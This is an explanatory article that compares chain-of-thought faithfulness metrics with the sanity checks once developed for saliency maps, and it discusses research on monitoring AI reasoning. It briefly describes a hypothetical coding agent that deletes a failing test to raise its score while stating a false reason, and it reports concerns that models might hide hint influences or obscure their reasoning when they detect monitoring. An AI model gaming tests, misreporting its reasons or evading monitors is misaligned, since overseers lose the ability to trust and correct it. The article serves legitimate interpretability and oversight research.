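# Testing chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics with the sanity checks developed for saliency maps

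## Saliency maps, chains of thought and what faithfulness means

Chain-of-thought faithfulness metrics score how accurately a language model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. Researchers have proposed several since 2023, and they can give opposite results on the same texts. Image recognition had a similar problem some years earlier with saliency maps, which are pictures meant to show which parts of a photograph a model relied on. Researchers devised sanity checks, simple experiments that a sound explanation method should pass, and some popular methods failed them. How far can such checks show that a chain-of-thought metric measures faithfulness rather than something else?

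### Two kinds of explanation

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much each part mattered to a model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels, and the map is an image that is brighter where the scores are higher. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early version, which ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score a classifier gives to a class such as "dog". In a linear classifier, with score S(I) = w·I + b, a pixel counts more the larger its weight. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the size of those derivatives, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would change the score a lot.

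A chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, because the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking or because the model was trained to write it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The chain of thought states that the third side is missing, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

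A chain of thought may lead up to an answer without showing how the model reached it, just as a pupil can copy an answer from a neighbour and fill in the working afterwards. People read both chains of thought and saliency maps as accounts of how the model got there, because the reasoning text comes before the answer and the map is computed from the network's own derivatives.

### Faithfulness and the properties people confuse with it

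*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

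*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of reasoning that is plausible but probably unfaithful. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no. When they swapped the two places, it often left out the hemispheres, reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. It answered no 198 times out of 200 to the first question and 126 times out of 200 to the second. Each chain of thought looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest a bias towards "no" that appears in neither. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the rewording may instead have changed which facts the model recalled.

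Correctness is a different matter again. Barez and colleagues describe a model that puts a triangle's hypotenuse at 16 when it should be 13, then a few lines later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides without any sign of a correction. The final answer is right, yet nobody following the written steps would have reached it. The opposite can happen too. Suppose a model writes that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 31, and answers 31 because of that slip. The answer is wrong and the text is a faithful record of how it came about. (Barez and colleagues would not call it faithful, since their own definition also requires sound reasoning. For testing metrics the narrower definition is more useful. A metric that gave credit for good arithmetic would partly be measuring the model's ability at arithmetic.)

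The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning text is monitorable for a given behaviour if a human or machine reader can detect that behaviour from it. For example, a coding agent might write in its reasoning that it will delete a failing test because the test is obsolete, when it is actually deleting the test because doing so raises its score. A monitor checking for deleted tests could detect the deletion from this reasoning, even though the stated reason is false.

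In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which faithfulness and monitorability diverged. In one, they asked open-weight models to look for security holes in code. When they suppressed the internal signal associated with spotting a vulnerability, the verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This is modest evidence that the stated step played a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models graded the main model's analyses with an accuracy of 0.42, although it saw the code, the reasoning and the reference answer. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. In the other experiment, the prompt contained a cue from a supposed authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor could tell perfectly whether the cue had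 changed the answer, but so could a rule that looked only at the final answer. The monitor's success is therefore not evidence that the reasoning was faithful or unfaithful.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) distinguishes an unfaithful text from one that is merely incomplete, a distinction researchers still argue about. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, spreads its computation over many components, so any short account of it has to leave things out. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a faithful text should disclose all the relevant causes but need not match the internal computation step for step. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation is an approximation that loses some information. Whether a metric rates a text as faithful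 therefore depends partly on how much omission its designers allowed.

### Testing a method and testing a metric

Faithfulness metrics can disagree about the same chains of thought. Zaman and Srivastava ran three small models on multi-step questions with a misleading cue in the prompt. Under a metric that only checks whether the text mentions the cue, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful in every setting. They then tested those same chains with a metric that makes the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For one of the models, at least half of the chains this second metric could assess counted as faithful. The gap may partly reflect different notions of faithfulness and partly error, and the metrics themselves have to be tested to tell which.

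The saliency checks mostly tested the saliency methods themselves. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues asked whether saliency maps change when the model's learned weights or its training labels are scrambled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recounts that one well-known method, Guided GradCAM, failed both tests. A saliency method is a fixed procedure applied to a network from outside, so if it gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one, the method is at fault.

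A model writes its own chain of thought, so there is no separate explanation method to test. The sanity checks instead test the metric that scores the explanation, often by rerunning the model. Scrambling the model will change its text, probably into nonsense, but that doesn't show that the metric works. The checks need to measure how the metric's score responds.

The closest precedent is therefore a less famous paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which examined the metrics researchers were using to rank saliency methods. A typical metric is computed by deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Tomsett and colleagues distinguished validity, whether a metric measures what it should, from reliability, whether it gives consistent results. Reliability is necessary for validity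 but does not guarantee it. Testing validity directly would require the true saliency maps, which nobody has, so they tested reliability on one small image classifier. The scores changed with details such as what replaced a deleted pixel, and they were statistically unreliable on individual maps. The different metrics also did not seem to measure the same thing.

In early experiments, they had tried to create ground truth by generating images from explicit rules, so that the correct map would follow from the rule. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what happened with more complex ones. Artificial test cases for chain-of-thought metrics raise the same concern.

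Saliency maps are also easier to compare across models because they are drawn over an image that exists independently of the model. An experimenter can hold the image fixed, swap the network, and compare the two maps pixel by pixel. Tomsett and colleagues could even add an edge detector as a baseline, since its output looks much like a saliency map but doesn't depend on the network. A chain of thought is the model's own output, so changing the model also changes the text, and there are no longer two explanations of the same thing to compare. Pasting the old text into the new model doesn't solve this, because the text isn't the new model's explanation.

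The model also conditions its answer on the reasoning it has just written, so that reasoning is part of the process as well as a report on it. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a causal chain of thought from a faithful one. A chain is causal if altering or removing its steps would change the answer, but it may still omit something else that mattered just as much.

### What it takes to validate a metric

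To validate a faithfulness metric, a researcher needs cases whose faithfulness has been established independently. Human labels cannot establish it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and that human judgements measure plausibility. Testing whether users do better with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent its reasoning. Labels from a second faithfulness metric are no better, since that metric needs validating too.

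The main remaining option is to construct the ground truth. The experimenter adds a cause to the situation, confirms that it drives the output, and then knows at least one thing that a faithful text should reflect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) observes that research on chains of thought gets its ground truth mostly in this way, from hints in the prompt, with one known cue and one predefined behaviour. Otherwise, because the internal computation "is not directly observable" (*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, 2026), researchers check whether the text fits what the model does across related questions. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose river questions work like this, call such consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

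Given cases like these, the metric's score should follow the known difference and nothing else. A common measure of the first half is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). It is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Take six invented chains of thought, with the faithful ones as the positives:

| Chain | Known status | Metric's score | Length in words |
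| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | faithful | 0.9 | 210 |
| B | faithful | 0.7 | 180 |
| C | faithful | 0.4 | 160 |
| D | unfaithful | 0.6 | 120 |
| E | unfaithful | 0.3 | 95 |
| F | unfaithful | 0.1 | 140 |

There are nine ways to pair a faithful chain with an unfaithful one. The metric scores the faithful chain higher in every pair except C and D, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score wouldn't change it, and it can't be used to set the threshold between faithful and unfaithful.

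In the last column, every faithful chain is longer than every unfaithful one, so word count has an AUROC of 1 and outperforms the metric, even though it doesn't measure faithfulness. A good AUROC on these six cases therefore means very little. The researcher would have to match the chains for length, and for any other incidental difference between the two groups, before the AUROC could count as evidence that the metric measures faithfulness.

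This problem can arise in practice. In the security study, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect whether its reasoning contained a given step, such as tracing the flow of data. The AUCs ran from 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that saw only the text did about equally well. Li and colleagues had also recorded the activations while the model was rereading its own text, so the activations may simply have reflected the words on the page. The high AUCs are therefore not strong evidence that the written steps correspond to something inside the model.

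### Why researchers need validated metrics now

Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The counts were 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for those on autonomous systems. They support continued use of the technique, which they grant helps people communicate with models and find errors, but they advise against treating the text as sufficient for interpretability without additional verification. Faithfulness metrics are an obvious candidate for that verification.

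Developers also rely on chains of thought for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring them for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that this would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last. By late 2026 it was typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

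OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, calls monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It tracks monitorability through two proxies: no-CoT capability, which is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and CoT controllability, which is how far a model can deliberately shape its written reasoning. An earlier OpenAI post warned that a model that detects monitoring might use this control to obscure its reasoning. Reasoning without a chain of thought improved in base models that predict text better and with some architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes from them that more capable models will be harder to monitor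 through their written reasoning. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitorability were weakening in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, some faster than they had expected.

Neither of OpenAI's proxies measures whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. A model that could have solved the problem without a chain of thought may still have written down exactly what it did. Faithfulness metrics are meant to measure this. Researchers have also discussed using them as a further proxy for monitorability, but Li and colleagues think that use needs its own justification. They propose that anyone making a claim about oversight should list the links it depends on, from computation to text and from text to the monitor's verdict, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or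 assumed. Under that scheme, the link from computation to text would still be marked as assumed if it rested on a score from a metric that nobody had checked against known cases.

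## The faithfulness metrics and what each one claims

Every faithfulness metric measures a proxy that is easier to observe than the model's reasoning process and should correlate with it. Many metrics measure how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. Others check whether the chain of thought mentions a known influence on the answer, is consistent with the rest of the model's behaviour, or reads like genuine reasoning. A chain of thought can score well on one metric and badly on another even if both measurements are correct.

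### Corrupting the text

The corruption metrics come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had their main model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing chains of thought that averaged four sentences. They then altered the text and had the model answer again. Each of their four alterations tests for a different way the text could be unfaithful.

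Early answering cuts the chain off before the first sentence and then after each sentence, prompting the model for an answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the later sentences didn't change it. This suggests post-hoc reasoning, which is written for an answer that was already settled. Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the chain provided and used the area over the curve as their score, so 0 means the answer never changed. The score was 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions.

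In the adding-mistakes test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the chain of thought to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplies the two figures to get 7.2%, one of the answer options. When the inserted error changes 24% to 20%, the model gets 6%, which is not an option, and picks 4.67%. The changed answer shows that the model is not ignoring the text.

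The other two alterations test whether the chain helps the model through something other than its stated reasoning. In paraphrasing, a second model that cannot see the question rewords the start of the chain, and the original model writes the rest. If the wording contained a coded message, rewording should destroy it and accuracy should fall. The filler tokens test replaces the whole chain with rows of dots. If the model only needs the extra computation that a longer text allows, dots should help as much as words. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy held up under paraphrasing and did not rise with dots, which is evidence against both explanations.

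Later researchers turned all four alterations into scores for individual chains, and this reversed the role of the dots. In the original experiment, a model that did better with dots would have been a sign of unfaithful reasoning. In the newer version, a chain counts as faithful if replacing it with dots changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give a binary and a continuous form. In the binary form, a chain is faithful if the answer changes after truncation, an added mistake or filler, or if it stays the same after paraphrasing. For the continuous form, let p be the probability of the model's top answer with the original chain, and p′ the probability of that same answer with the corrupted one:

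- early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens: score = p − p′
- paraphrasing: score = 1 − (p − p′)

They keep the sign of the difference because a corruption that makes the model more confident should not count as evidence that the chain is faithful. Their version of early answering cuts the text once, keeping only the first third.

These scores estimate how much the answer depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues point out that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it isn't post-hoc. For example, a person who knows that 4 + 7 is 11 can write "I remembered it", which is accurate but doesn't affect the answer. The same problem affects comparisons between models. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues describe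 the larger model's reasoning as less faithful, but they also suggest that it may have been able to answer confidently without the text. That alone would not make the text a false account.

### Removing one step at a time

Step removal deletes a single step and leaves the others in place. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of over 1,000 chains of thought labelled for faithfulness, includes a metric of this kind. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, write it as an average over the T steps of a chain, where a is the answer the model originally gave:

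score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

A high score means the answer depends on many of the steps, or very strongly on a few. Because the score uses absolute values, a step counts whether removing it makes the answer more or less likely.

An invented example shows how far these scores can disagree. Pens come in boxes of 12. Maya buys 7 boxes and gives away 9 pens. How many pens does she have left? The model answers 75 after writing three steps:

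1. Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens.
2. Maya gives away 9.
3. 84 − 9 = 75.

Suppose an experimenter alters the chain and records how likely the model then is to answer 75:

| Text before the answer | P(75) |
| --- | --- |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 0.95 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.92 |
| Steps 1 and 3 | 0.94 |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 0.93 |
| Step 1 only | 0.90 |
| No text | 0.60 |
| Rows of dots | 0.25 |

Early answering with only the first of the three steps gives a score of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Step removal gives 0.02, the average of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03. Filler tokens give 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. According to the first two scores, the model barely uses its chain of thought, but according to the third, it relies on it heavily.

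The main reason is that the number 84 appears in both step 1 and step 3. If the experimenter deletes one of these steps, the model can still find 84 in the other, so step removal gives a low score even if the model needs to read that number somewhere. Early answering keeps the multiplication step, and the subtraction is easy. The dots remove 84 altogether, but the model still gives 75 a probability of 0.60 with no text at all, so losing the text accounts for only half of the 0.70 drop, and the dots themselves cause the rest.

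*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a related metric that may cope better with repetition. It shifts the numbers in a step and in the surrounding text by small random amounts, rather than deleting the step, so an intact copy of a number elsewhere is less likely to hide the step's effect. The paper calls steps that make little difference to the answer "decorative".

### Mentioning a known cause

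Hint verbalization starts from the prompt. The experimenter asks a question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint presumably influenced it, and the experimenter checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The usual summary is a rate:

verbalization rate = switches to the hinted answer with a mention of the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

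This rate estimates how often the model discloses one particular cause. *Lie to Me* (2026) explains that disclosure matters for oversight because people who monitor a model's reasoning get a false sense of security if it leaves out things that influenced the model. But the rate doesn't measure whether the rest of the text is faithful. A model could write that the user suggested A and then add a page of algebra that played no part in its answer, and the chain would still pass.

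Deciding what counts as a mention also takes judgement. The chain might include "the user leans towards A" without giving it as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that the score depends on which classifier makes this decision. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that a model may not recognise the hint as an influence, so we shouldn't expect the model to report it. In that case the model wouldn't be hiding anything, but the chain would still omit a cause of the answer.

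The rate leaves out the cases where the answer stayed the same, and how a metric scores those cases matters. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several metrics on the same models and counted a chain as unfaithful only if the hint changed the answer and the text didn't mention the hint. On one dataset GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 100% on this test and 0% on early answering and filler tokens. Both results arose because GPT-2 hardly ever changed its answer, whatever they did to the input. An unchanged answer counts as faithful on the hint test, but on the corruption metrics it counts as proof that the model ignored its reasoning.

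### Consistency with the model's other behaviour

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output. In the version that Zaman and Srivastava use, the observer is a smaller language model, and the score for one question is:

simulatability = (1 if the observer predicts the output from the question and explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it predicts the output from the question alone, otherwise 0)

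The result is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. This is a problem for chains of thought because most of them end by stating the answer, which the observer only has to copy. Zaman and Srivastava apply the metric to explanations that the model writes after answering, but these can also give the answer away.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoid this by having the observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They found that the explanations consistently helped, and present this as a positive case for faithfulness. It is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the model, but the misleading highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined would also help an observer.

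CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced, compares the parts of the input that matter for the answer with the parts that matter for the explanation. It uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input tokens (words or pieces of words) by hiding different combinations of them and recording how the output's probability changes. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j for the answer.
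2. Divide by the total size of the values, rⱼ = φⱼ ÷ Σᵢ|φᵢ|, so that answers and explanations are on the same scale.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the sizes of the ratios to get one number per input token.
4. Compare the list for the answer with the list for the explanation: CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance.

The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. Suppose that in the pens question the numbers 7, 12 and 9 contribute 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to the answer, but 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation. CC-SHAP is then about 0.49, because the answer depends mostly on 7 and 12, the numbers being multiplied, and the explanation depends mostly on the 9.

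This avoids editing the explanation and gives a graded result, but it compares which inputs the model used, not how it used them. A model could use the same three numbers for its answer and its explanation, multiply them in one case and add them in the other, and still score 1. Parcalabescu and Frank call the score a measure of self-consistency, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they say the same of the other tests they ran.

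### Unlearning a step

Removing a sentence from a model's prompt may leave the same information in the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to remove the information from the weights. They have the model answer each question with and without a chain of thought, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree. For each sentence of the chain, they train a separate copy of the model for five rounds to assign lower probability to the sentence's content words. The copy then answers the question without writing any reasoning.

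They propose two scores. Let y be the original answer, M the original model and Mᵢ the copy that has unlearned step i:

- FF-HARD = 1 if unlearning at least one step changes the answer, otherwise 0
- FF-SOFT for step i = P(y | M) − P(y | Mᵢ)

FF-HARD classifies the whole chain, and FF-SOFT ranks its steps. Both estimate whether the model needs the information in a step to answer without a chain of thought, which is different from whether its answer depends on the text. The method only applies where the model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning, so early answering would find a match even with no text. FF-HARD can still rate such a chain as faithful, because the written steps may describe what the model does internally. Because of this restriction, Zaman and Srivastava could assess only some of the chains this way in their study of chains that didn't mention a misleading cue.

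Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four sets of questions, and unlearning changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of chains. For Llama-3-8B on a set of school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 40% of chains, while adding mistakes changed it for 16%. The paper also includes two checks on the unlearning. Efficacy, the proportional fall in the probability of the unlearned step, (p_before − p_after) ÷ p_before, shows whether the training worked. Specificity, the share of answers to 20 other questions that stayed the same, was mostly above 95%, so unlearning did not badly damage the models.

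FF-HARD is meant as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided that the changes in the model's answer come from unlearning the step. It can miss a faithful chain if the model has another way to reach the answer or if the unlearning fails.

*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested that proviso with two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question's chain. In the other, it unlearned the original reasoning step with its words shuffled. For Llama-3-8B, unlearning the real steps changed the answer for 36.3% of chains, compared with 22.1% for irrelevant sentences and 24.7% for shuffled ones. In one case, the model changed its answer about whether eyeglasses refract light after unlearning the irrelevant sentence "It could take years or even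 decades for them to decompose naturally."

Most of the original effect therefore also appears when the model unlearns something unrelated to the question. This is compatible with the high specificity because FF-HARD counts a chain as faithful if any one of many attempts changes the answer. A chain of five steps, with five rounds of training each, gives 25 attempts. If each had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 22% of chains would count as faithful. The rounds build on each other, so they aren't independent. This explanation also fits another of their findings, that both the original score and the control scores rise with the number of steps.

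Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest subtracting the control rate from the original rate, which gives 14.2 percentage points for irrelevant sentences and 11.6 for shuffled ones. This is an improvement, but they acknowledge that the subtraction may be inexact, because a model may be able to reconstruct a shuffled sentence and some sentences disturb the weights more than others. The corrected figure is also a rate for a whole dataset, so it can't show which chains changed for the right reason.

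### Having another model judge the text

The simplest method is to have a language model read the chain of thought and rate it. Angdembay and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, the answer options and the full response, but not the correct answer, and asked it to rate unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. They used that number as the score without further calculation. They used one fixed prompt, written before they saw any results.

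A judge can detect a conclusion that doesn't follow from the steps, or a sudden jump to an answer. But it has no access to the process that produced the text, so it estimates how much the text reads like genuine reasoning. A judge that saw only one chain from the river example of Arcuschin and colleagues would have had little evidence to work with. Judges agree with human labels better than the other metrics do, but human annotators also work largely from the text.

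Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours answer B, and the model switches to B and writes a clean derivation that doesn't mention the professor. Hint verbalization counts this chain as unfaithful. A judge who sees only the question and the derivation may well find it convincing, and simulatability can be high because the derivation points to B. Early answering gives a low score if the model would have answered B as soon as it read the professor's view, because truncating the chain then doesn't change the answer. It gives a high score if the hint changed the derivation and the derivation led the model to B, because truncation then does change the answer. Only hint verbalization measures whether the chain leaves out the professor, and its result would be the same if the derivation had no effect on the answer.

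### When the test changes the process

Corruption metrics count a changed answer as evidence that the model lost information it was using. But the answer may change just because the text is strange, since models rarely see reasoning that consists of dots or stops in the middle of a word. Lanham and colleagues raised this possibility when long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks.

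In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the prompt told a model to accept that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, then asked whether he plays baseball. With the full chain of thought, the model answered "no" with probability 0.96. When early answering cut the chain to "Satchel Paige profess", that probability fell to 0.05, giving a very high faithfulness score of 0.91. But the prompt still contained the statement about hurling, so the model had all the information it needed. The probability may have fallen because the sentence was broken off, or because the model relied on what it already knew about Paige.

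Saliency metrics that delete pixels and measure the effect on the classifier had the same problem. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how much of that effect can come from the deletion itself. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on normal photographs, but only 0.5% accurate when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it because it had never seen such images.

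The remove-and-retrain test deletes the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, and trains a new model each time. It was checked on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the first deletions removed only uninformative features, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the deletions reached the informative ones.

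Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that, after retraining, the model being tested is no longer the one the saliency map was meant to explain. In the artificial data, for example, the 12 uninformative features shared their noise with the other 4, so the original model could have used them to cancel it out. If it did, it depended on them, and the retrained models had to learn something else. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the test also has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

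Retraining would have an even greater drawback for chains of thought. A language model trained to answer after rows of dots would become used to them, but it would also learn to answer without its reasoning, and the metric is supposed to detect reliance on that reasoning. Milder corruptions are more practical. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole text with a single group of three dots instead of a long row. On three of their four tasks, this raised diagnosticity, the share of faithful-unfaithful pairs in which a metric scores the faithful explanation higher. Ending truncated text at a sensible point narrowed the gap between their two models on three tasks and widened it on the fourth. Comparing against an empty chain, as in the pens example, would also help to separate the effect of losing content from the effect of adding odd content.

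The objection so far is that strange text can make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study at Brown University, found a distortion in the opposite direction. The researchers had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step. They changed a digit in the middle of the working, for example from 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, and checked whether the next number became 641 or stayed at 541. Across the steps tested, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the end, where it only had to copy the final sum, it followed the edit about half the time.

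The usual reading is that the model often ignored its own working, but Kang and colleagues suspected that it was detecting the edits and compensating for them. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text, on unedited problems and forced it to use those patterns on edited ones. For the second addition step, the share of answers that followed the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns from other edited problems, the share was only 14.7%, so holding attention fixed was not enough to produce the increase. The model apparently relies on this step much more when it is unedited. However, imposing attention patterns is also an intervention, so the 73.3% figure doesn't measure ordinary behaviour either.

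Kang and colleagues also let the model continue writing after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 44 the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 6 it added an unnecessary step that brought it back to the right sum, in 8 it gave the right sum without accounting for the error, and in only 2 did it carry the error through to a wrong answer. A metric based on the final answer, such as adding mistakes, would count 58 of the 60 as unfaithful, including the 44 open corrections. Some of those corrections may be unfaithful, since they note that a model could spot the error because it already knew the answer. These results come from easy sums, which the model may be able to do without any working, and the effect may be smaller on harder problems.

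Saffarini's *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI* uses a protocol that separates following a text from solving the problem. It tests eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems. Each model received its own reasoning with one of four errors inserted. The companion paper, *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, lists these errors as wrong arithmetic, a reversed logical step, a swapped fact and a deleted step. The model then had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Over 1,320 trials, the faithfulness rate was 56.1%. It was 67% to 69% for the newest models and 35% to 42% for the smallest.

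Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the larger model depending less on its text. The two results may not conflict, because Saffarini's models were instructed to follow the text, and newer models may be better at following instructions. The companion paper applies a stricter test, which requires that the answer stay the same despite the error and that the model be able to repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked. About a fifth of trials met it.

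Saffarini also asked the models whether a corrupted chain contained an error. They detected it 4.1% of the time with a hint and 1.5% without. (When the chains followed a rigid "Step 1, Step 2" template, apparent detection rose above 95% because the models could find the error by matching text.) The two low rates are far below the 44 open corrections out of 60 at Brown, but the tasks were different. GPT-OSS-20B encountered the error while still working out a sum, whereas Saffarini's models were inspecting a finished text. If the low rates are right, noticing errors is a less likely explanation for why these models depart from their reasoning, although a model can also compensate for an error internally without reporting it.

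## Randomization tests for saliency maps

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested saliency methods in two ways. The parameter randomization test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. The data randomization test trained a network on shuffled labels. Some widely used saliency methods produced nearly the same maps with randomization as without it, and others did not.

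### The methods they tested

The simplest method is the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, ∂S/∂x, where S is the class score and x is the input image. Backpropagation computes it one layer at a time, from the class score back to the pixels.

Guided Backpropagation changes one step of this calculation. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and set negative ones to zero. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative derivatives to zero on the way back through each ReLU. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, which tend to be noisy.

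GradCAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. It has three steps:

1. Average the derivative of the class score over each feature map, to get one weight per map.
2. Add up the feature maps using those weights.
3. Set negative values to zero.

The result is a blurry heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail.

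Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a baseline x̄, usually a black image. It averages the gradient over a series of images that lead from the baseline to x, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a black baseline, x − x̄ equals the image, so the saliency map includes the image as a multiplier. Several other methods multiply by a similar term.

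### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a model that has two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input has three times as much influence as the second. If an experimenter changes the weights to −1 and 2, the second input has more influence, and raising the first now lowers the output. A saliency method that still returned (3, 1) would be describing the old model.

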